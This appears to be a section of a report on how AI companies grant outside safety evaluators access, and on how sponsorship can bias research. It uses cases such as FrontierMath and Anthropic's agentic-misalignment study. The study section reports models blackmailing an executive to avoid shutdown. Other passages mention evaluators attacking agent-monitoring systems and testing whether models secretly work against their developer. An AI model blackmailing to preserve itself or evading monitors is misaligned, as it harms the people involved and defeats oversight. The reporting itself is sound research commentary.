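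OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator and company | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with near-employee access | No customer data, privileged material or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people spend four months testing whether models could secretly work against the company | OpenAI chooses which staff they can speak to |
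| METR at OpenAI | Looks for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers only that run, with a broader second assessment not yet settled |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Spends six weeks checking OpenAI's own alignment tests | Can't publish results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Studies model internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

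The evaluators get far more access than a public API offers. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can see some source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. But this is less than Altman promised. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they have no access to the company's internal chat, and that none of the four firms will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Whether it does may be the most important question for evaluators with inside access, because nobody can answer it by testing a model.

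Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Employees may also be cautious about what they share. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside collaboration. Mowshowitz argues that the firings, justified or not, could discourage others from speaking to evaluators.

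The investigation of that attack shows why outside researchers need enough time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit had only six days at OpenAI, over three visits. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or missed key details. METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

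Longer visits have already produced useful results. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR and Redwood employees spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and also found new weaknesses. Both companies let the outsiders publish an account of the work.

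A company can still decide not to invite outside researchers back. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the report on the Hugging Face attack, praised the investigators but objected that their access to future incidents depended entirely on OpenAI's goodwill. Philanthropic funding doesn't solve this. Guaranteeing access for a fixed term of several years would help, as would a rule that the company can end the arrangement only for a stated reason, such as a security breach.

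Better access also won't make the tests reliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to know whether results apply much beyond the specific settings in which researchers test a model. Embedded evaluators can compare test results with how models behaved in real use inside the company, but they may miss behavior that appears only after release.

The pledges have so far helped very few people. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI have a total of 12 members, while McAleese counted more than 500 technical safety researchers outside the frontier companies. A doctoral student with an independent grant still has only the public API and open models. Konwinski's research commons would serve many more people like her, but it too would need the companies to share their best models. Regulators could require them to share more, but the EU's code of practice calls only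 for evaluators to have "appropriate" access and, as Charnock and colleagues point out, doesn't define what that means in practice.

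## Whether funding changes what researchers find and publish

Sponsors might influence findings even when researchers have all the access they need. Medicine has by far the best evidence on this, because companies, governments and charities have all paid for trials of the same kinds of products. In Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Andreas Lundh and four colleagues combined 75 papers that had compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

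### Sponsored trials of drugs and devices

Lundh and his colleagues reported most of their results as risk ratios. A ratio of 1 means that a feature was equally common in sponsored studies and other studies, and 1.27 means that it was 27 percent more common in sponsored studies.

| Feature | Risk ratio for sponsored studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results showed that the product worked | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
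| Overall conclusions favored the product | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favored the product | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agreed with the results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 | 13 |

If 50 of every 100 independent trials favored a product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 sponsored trials did. The review rated the evidence for this ratio as moderate quality and the evidence on overall conclusions as low quality.

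The sponsored studies were about as good as the others at randomly assigning patients to groups, following them to the end and reporting the outcomes they had planned to measure. They were better at blinding, which keeps people from knowing who received which treatment. So a reader who checked a sponsored trial for the usual faults would probably have missed the bias.

Sponsors can get this pattern without pressuring anyone. In an honest trial, a company's new painkiller may beat a placebo or a low dose of a rival drug and still be worse than what doctors normally prescribe. TranspariMED (2017), which campaigns for open reporting of medical research, notes that the review named the framing of questions and the selective reporting of favorable results as common ways for sponsors to influence outcomes.

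Selective publication could produce the whole effect. Suppose companies and independent funders each run the same 100 trials, half of which favor the product. The independent funders publish everything, while the companies publish their 50 favorable trials but withhold 21 of the 50 unfavorable ones. Then 50 of the companies' 79 published trials are favorable, or 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for the independent funders. The risk ratio is 1.27 even though nobody has altered a result.

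Lundh and his colleagues concluded that sponsorship by the manufacturer leads to more favorable findings. But companies may mostly sponsor trials of products that already look promising, in which case part of the difference isn't bias. A comparison of published studies can't fully separate the effect of sponsorship from that of companies' choice of products.

Industry funding may bias results less when a study also has other funders. In the trials covered by *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favored the sponsor's product in 279 of the 303 funded only by industry (92 percent) and in 85 of the 106 that also had other funders (80 percent). But the other funders may have preferred trials of products that were less certain to work, and 80 percent is still high.

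### What carries over to AI safety

The problem of easy comparisons applies directly to AI safety research. Suppose a company pays an outside team to test its monitor for misbehaving AI agents on last year's models. The team could truthfully report that the monitor caught almost all the misbehavior, and readers might conclude that it would work as well on the newest models.

Selective publication may be a bigger problem in AI than in medicine. Drug companies generally have to register trials before they begin, so outsiders can notice when the results are never published. An AI safety team, whoever funds it, can run 20 experiments, publish three and leave no public record of the rest.

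Drug trials are a weaker comparison when it comes to what the sponsor wants. A drug company wants its product to pass the trial, but OpenAI had no similar stake in Venhoff's research on how language models reason, because no particular answer would help it sell ChatGPT. A company that relied on a faulty method for detecting deception would also be among the first to suffer when the method failed. The closest parallels to drug trials are evaluations of a sponsor's own models and studies of the sponsor's behavior, since a bad result can delay a release or bring in regulators.

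The evidence from medicine is also weakest on harms, which are the main thing AI safety researchers look for. Only four papers in the Cochrane review compared results on harms. The confidence interval is so wide that sponsored studies could have been a third less likely than other studies to report favorable results, or almost three times as likely.

Nobody seems to have done a study like this for AI safety. *Epistemic Corruption* explains that such studies are easier in medicine because most trial reports declare who paid, and trials in one area are often similar enough to combine. An AI safety paper can declare all its funding without mentioning that a co-author hopes to work for an AI company.

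There are enough papers to compare sponsored research with independent research. Detecting a difference as large as 64 percent against 50 percent in the share of favorable results would take roughly 200 papers of each kind, and Strauss and colleagues found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability at just 11 institutions. Deciding which results count as favorable would be much harder than finding enough papers. A paper showing that a model can deceive its users looks bad for the developer, but it may also persuade customers that the developer is careful.

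### Company money in computer science

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), the best-known study of company funding in computer science, measured how many professors receive it. Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites of the 267 tenure-track computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for grants or awards from 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI.

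| Faculty | Company money | None | Unknown | Share of those known | Possible share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29–73% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36–74% |
| At least one paper on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39–71% |

The last column, which is not in the study, shows how much the unknowns matter. The low figure applies if none of them had company money, and the high figure applies if all of them did.

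Abdalla and Abdalla emphasize that most of the ethics faculty with known funding had taken company money. But the share was the same for AI faculty in general, so the companies don't seem to have singled out people who study ethics. Thirty-two of the 33 ethics faculty with enough information had a tie to the companies when the study also counted company money for a professor's own graduate training and any past job at one of the companies, even a summer internship 15 years earlier.

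Abdalla and Abdalla say that the four elite universities they studied may not represent others, and that they can't prove companies intend to influence anyone. They didn't test whether funded professors reached different conclusions from unfunded ones. They base their argument that funding has this effect mostly on the history of the tobacco industry.

The tobacco industry's research council said in 1986 that it had given more than $130 million to independent scientists, who had published nearly 2,600 papers. Much of this research was good, but most of the money went to subjects other than tobacco's effects on health. In a 1990 trial over cigarettes, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that the council had supported. So the companies benefited without needing any scientist to say that smoking was safe. Outsiders learned the industry's motives only when lawsuits forced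 it to release its documents. No comparable set of documents exists for AI.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues suspect a similar shift of blame in misinformation research. They point to researchers' interest in having users label false posts, which makes stopping the spread of those posts seem like the users' responsibility rather than the platform's.

More recent studies offer only indirect evidence. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that industry-funded papers increasingly cite one another and tend to cite recent work. This could help companies' assumptions spread, but citations don't show whether a paper's results suited its sponsor. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), which covers research on language technology, warns that researchers could help a company by sounding more or less certain than the evidence warrants. It also cites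 a review of nutrition research in which studies funded entirely by industry were seven times more likely to reach favorable conclusions than studies with no industry funding.

Sponsors sometimes accept that funding can influence research. Abdalla and Abdalla note that Google questioned the work of a group critical of Google because Oracle, another technology company, had funded the group.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

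In November 2024, Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics test for AI models. The test measures capability rather than safety, but the case shows what can go wrong when an outside evaluator depends on a company it evaluates.

Epoch approached several possible funders before OpenAI agreed to pay, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for 50 that Epoch would hold back to check results independently.

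More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and most thought only Epoch would use them, according to a contractor's account reported by The Decoder. Epoch didn't mention OpenAI when it released the test.

On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored 25.2 percent on FrontierMath, up from a previous best of 2.0 percent. A new version of Epoch's paper, dated the same day, thanked OpenAI for its support. In a January LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a contractor complained that the people who wrote the problems should have been told that their work might help OpenAI improve its models.

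Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized and said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. He also said that OpenAI had made only a verbal agreement not to train on the problems. A reader replied in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, "Get that agreement in writing," and offered to bet at even odds that OpenAI would refuse. Fortune (2025) quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus calling OpenAI's presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful".

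OpenAI staff denied using the problems to guide o3's development. Epoch couldn't confirm the score because it was still preparing the 50 problems it meant to hold back. In April 2025, Epoch tested the publicly released version of o3 and got about 10 percent. This doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated, because the public version differed from the one in the announcement, and OpenAI may have let its model use more computing power or tested it on a different set of problems.

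There is no good evidence that OpenAI's money changed a FrontierMath score, and Epoch later published a much less flattering one. But the arrangement made comparisons between OpenAI's models and its rivals' harder to trust, because OpenAI could see most of the answers to a test they all took. The mathematicians also lost the chance to refuse to take part. Our World in Data, which republishes FrontierMath results, now tells readers that OpenAI funded the test and that OpenAI's models are among those tested.

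### Facebook and the 2020 election

In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over misused personal data, Mark Zuckerberg told the US Congress that independent academics would study social media's role in elections and that Facebook would have no control over what they published. In 2020, Facebook (now Meta) worked with outside academics on a large study of the company's effects on the US presidential election.

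Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the outside team and chose its other 15 members. Meta covered the costs of the research but did not pay the academics. They registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, and the lead academics had final say over the papers' content. Meta could object only on privacy or legal grounds. These terms are better than those of many company grants.

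The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in 2023. In one experiment, some consenting users saw posts in chronological order for three months, while others kept Meta's algorithmically ranked feed. Users with the chronological feed spent less time on the platform and saw more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not become measurably more or less polarized. Meta presented the papers as further evidence that its platforms alone do not cause harmful polarization.

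Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as its independent rapporteur. He thought the research was rigorous and ethical but should not be a model for later collaborations, and he described the project as "independence by permission". Meta's employees handled the raw data and knew what information the company had. The academics could ask for an analysis only if they knew enough about Meta's systems to think of it.

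A 2024 critique in *Science* by Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues shows why this mattered. Around the election, Meta had introduced emergency changes to its algorithm that reduced the spread of misinformation. So for at least part of the three months, the experiment compared the time-ordered feed with a ranked feed that carried less misinformation than usual. The finding may be right for those weeks and still be weak evidence about Facebook in an ordinary year. This is the same kind of easy comparison as in the drug trials, and it can happen even if everyone follows the rules and nobody plans it.

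### A study that made its sponsor look bad

Company-supported research sometimes produces unflattering findings. In June 2025, Anthropic published a study of what it called agentic misalignment. Its staff and outside collaborators tested 16 models from several developers as email assistants at fictional companies. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and that he was having an affair.

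Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both tried to blackmail the executive in 96 percent of runs, the highest rate in the study. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80 percent. If the researchers had wanted to protect Anthropic, they could have left out Opus 4 or chosen a scenario in which it blackmailed less often. They released their code so that others could repeat the tests.

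The study is strong evidence against the simplest version of the capture argument, in which a company suppresses whatever makes its products look bad. It is weaker evidence about whether grants influence outside researchers. Most of the people who wrote it worked at Anthropic, which could have kept it private, and outsiders don't know what the company has decided not to publish.

The findings may not have hurt Anthropic much. The scenarios were artificial, and the researchers said they knew of no such behavior in real use. Other companies' models also behaved badly, so customers had little reason to switch. Anthropic also tells the public that advanced AI is dangerous and that it takes the danger seriously, and the study supports both claims. A harder test of the funding's influence would be whether an outside researcher funded by Anthropic could conclude that the company should have delayed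 a profitable model and still get another grant.

### Six terms of a firewall

Funders can give up specific powers over the research they pay for, though they can't promise that their money will have no effect. A good firewall between funders and researchers would cover at least six of these powers.

The most important safeguard is having people who don't work for the sponsor choose both the topics and the teams, because readers can't detect a biased choice of question from the finished paper. In the 2020 election study, academics chose the team but Meta had to approve the experiments, so this protection was only partial.

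Sponsors often ask to review drafts before publication. AI research needs some review of this kind, since a draft may contain a working method for getting dangerous information out of a model. But the sponsor should have a short deadline and be able to request cuts only for a few specified reasons, and the rest of the draft should not need its approval.

Publication rights let researchers report what they find, and a duty to publish reduces the number of unfavorable results that go unpublished. Ownership of data, code and test questions needs a separate clause, as FrontierMath showed, because a sponsor's ownership of the test is a problem even if the researchers are free to publish the scores.

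The fifth term is that researchers disclose what the sponsor did as well as what it paid. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* found that, of 95 statin trials that declared industry funding, only 20 described the sponsor's role, and in 19 of those the sponsor had taken part in the work. AI researchers sometimes disclose even less. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that a prominent paper on AI policy didn't disclose the industry affiliations of five of its 17 authors, one of whom was a vice president at Meta. No contract should forbid researchers to name their sponsor, as Epoch's did for a time.

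Worry about whether a grant will be renewed can hold back a researcher who is otherwise free to publish, and this pressure is the easiest to overlook. Guaranteeing funding for several years or having someone other than the funder decide on renewal would help, but neither would do much to reduce the influence of a fellow's hope of being hired.

### OpenAI's grant for research on children

In November 2026, OpenAI committed $2 million to an international research network on AI and children. According to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*, the money will support tools for measuring the risks and opportunities of AI for children. Under a charter that OpenAI signed at the Paris Peace Forum, an annual meeting on global governance, research teams keep control of their conclusions, and findings will be published even if negative or inconclusive.

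The grant appears to be part of a larger pledge of €8 million ($8.9 million). The National's *UAE among dozens of countries to sign AI safety declaration* (2026) attributes the pledge to AI developers, including Anthropic, and safety organizations. ABC Color's *Más de 50 países se comprometen a situar derechos de infancia* (2026) names Common Sense Media as one of the backers. If the grant is part of this pledge, OpenAI is providing a bit more than a fifth of the money. A team with several sponsors might keep its funding even if it upset OpenAI.

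The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, has taken money for much longer from an industry that its findings can hurt. Since 1980, roughly half of its core budget has come from the US Environmental Protection Agency and half from carmakers. One committee of outside scientists chooses the research. Another, which has no part in that choice, reviews the finished work and publishes a commentary with it.

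| Term | OpenAI's grant for the children's network | Health Effects Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | OpenAI does not say who chooses the teams | A committee of outside scientists |
| Prior review | OpenAI does not say | A separate scientific committee |
| Publication | Includes negative and inconclusive results | Includes results that sponsors may dislike |
| Ownership | OpenAI does not say who owns the tools or data | Aims to be open about data and methods |
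| Disclosure | Sum and purpose announced, but no teams | Names government and industry as its sponsors |
| Renewal | No timetable or later funding announced | Sponsors fund the institute, not individual teams |

Unlike many sponsors, OpenAI has made a clear promise about publication, but most of the other terms are still open. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026) notes that the company named no research teams and did not explain how they would divide the money. The charter may settle some of this, but it is not binding, according to Boursorama's *IA générative* (2026).

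OpenAI is also spending more on a similar subject through its own program. In September it offered $5 million for research on how generative AI affects people aged 13 to 17, with up to $1 million per project. SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026), a blog post, notes that applications opened three weeks after OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The program's criteria include "independence and credibility", meaning that a project should produce trustworthy findings whether or not they favor AI companies. This is a good criterion, but if OpenAI's staff apply it, they will decide which critics are credible.

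Carmakers provided half the funding for the Health Effects Institute, but its work strengthened the case for pollution rules that would cost them money. No AI grant program has yet faced such a test. In 1993, Harvard researchers reported that people in heavily polluted American cities died earlier than people in cleaner ones. The government relied on this study when it proposed stricter limits on fine particles, and industry groups demanded the raw data. Harvard gave the data to the institute, which had a new team reanalyze them. In 2000 the team confirmed the main result.

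The government's half of the budget probably made this easier, because the carmakers could not have closed the institute by themselves without a public fight. The AI Safety Fund has no government money, and the companies' own association now runs it.

Air pollution researchers can also measure the air outside a school without asking a carmaker. No contract can give AI researchers that advantage. They can survey the children at that school about chatbots, but only the companies have full records of the conversations. The coalition of governments behind the children's network has asked developers to open their models and data to independent researchers, according to El Balad's *إطلاق خارطة طريق لتحالف حقوق الطفل وحمايته في عصر الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Companies were due to make commitments on access in the charter, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant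 un risque pour les enfants* (2026). If OpenAI keeps such a commitment, the access will probably help the research more than the company's $2 million.
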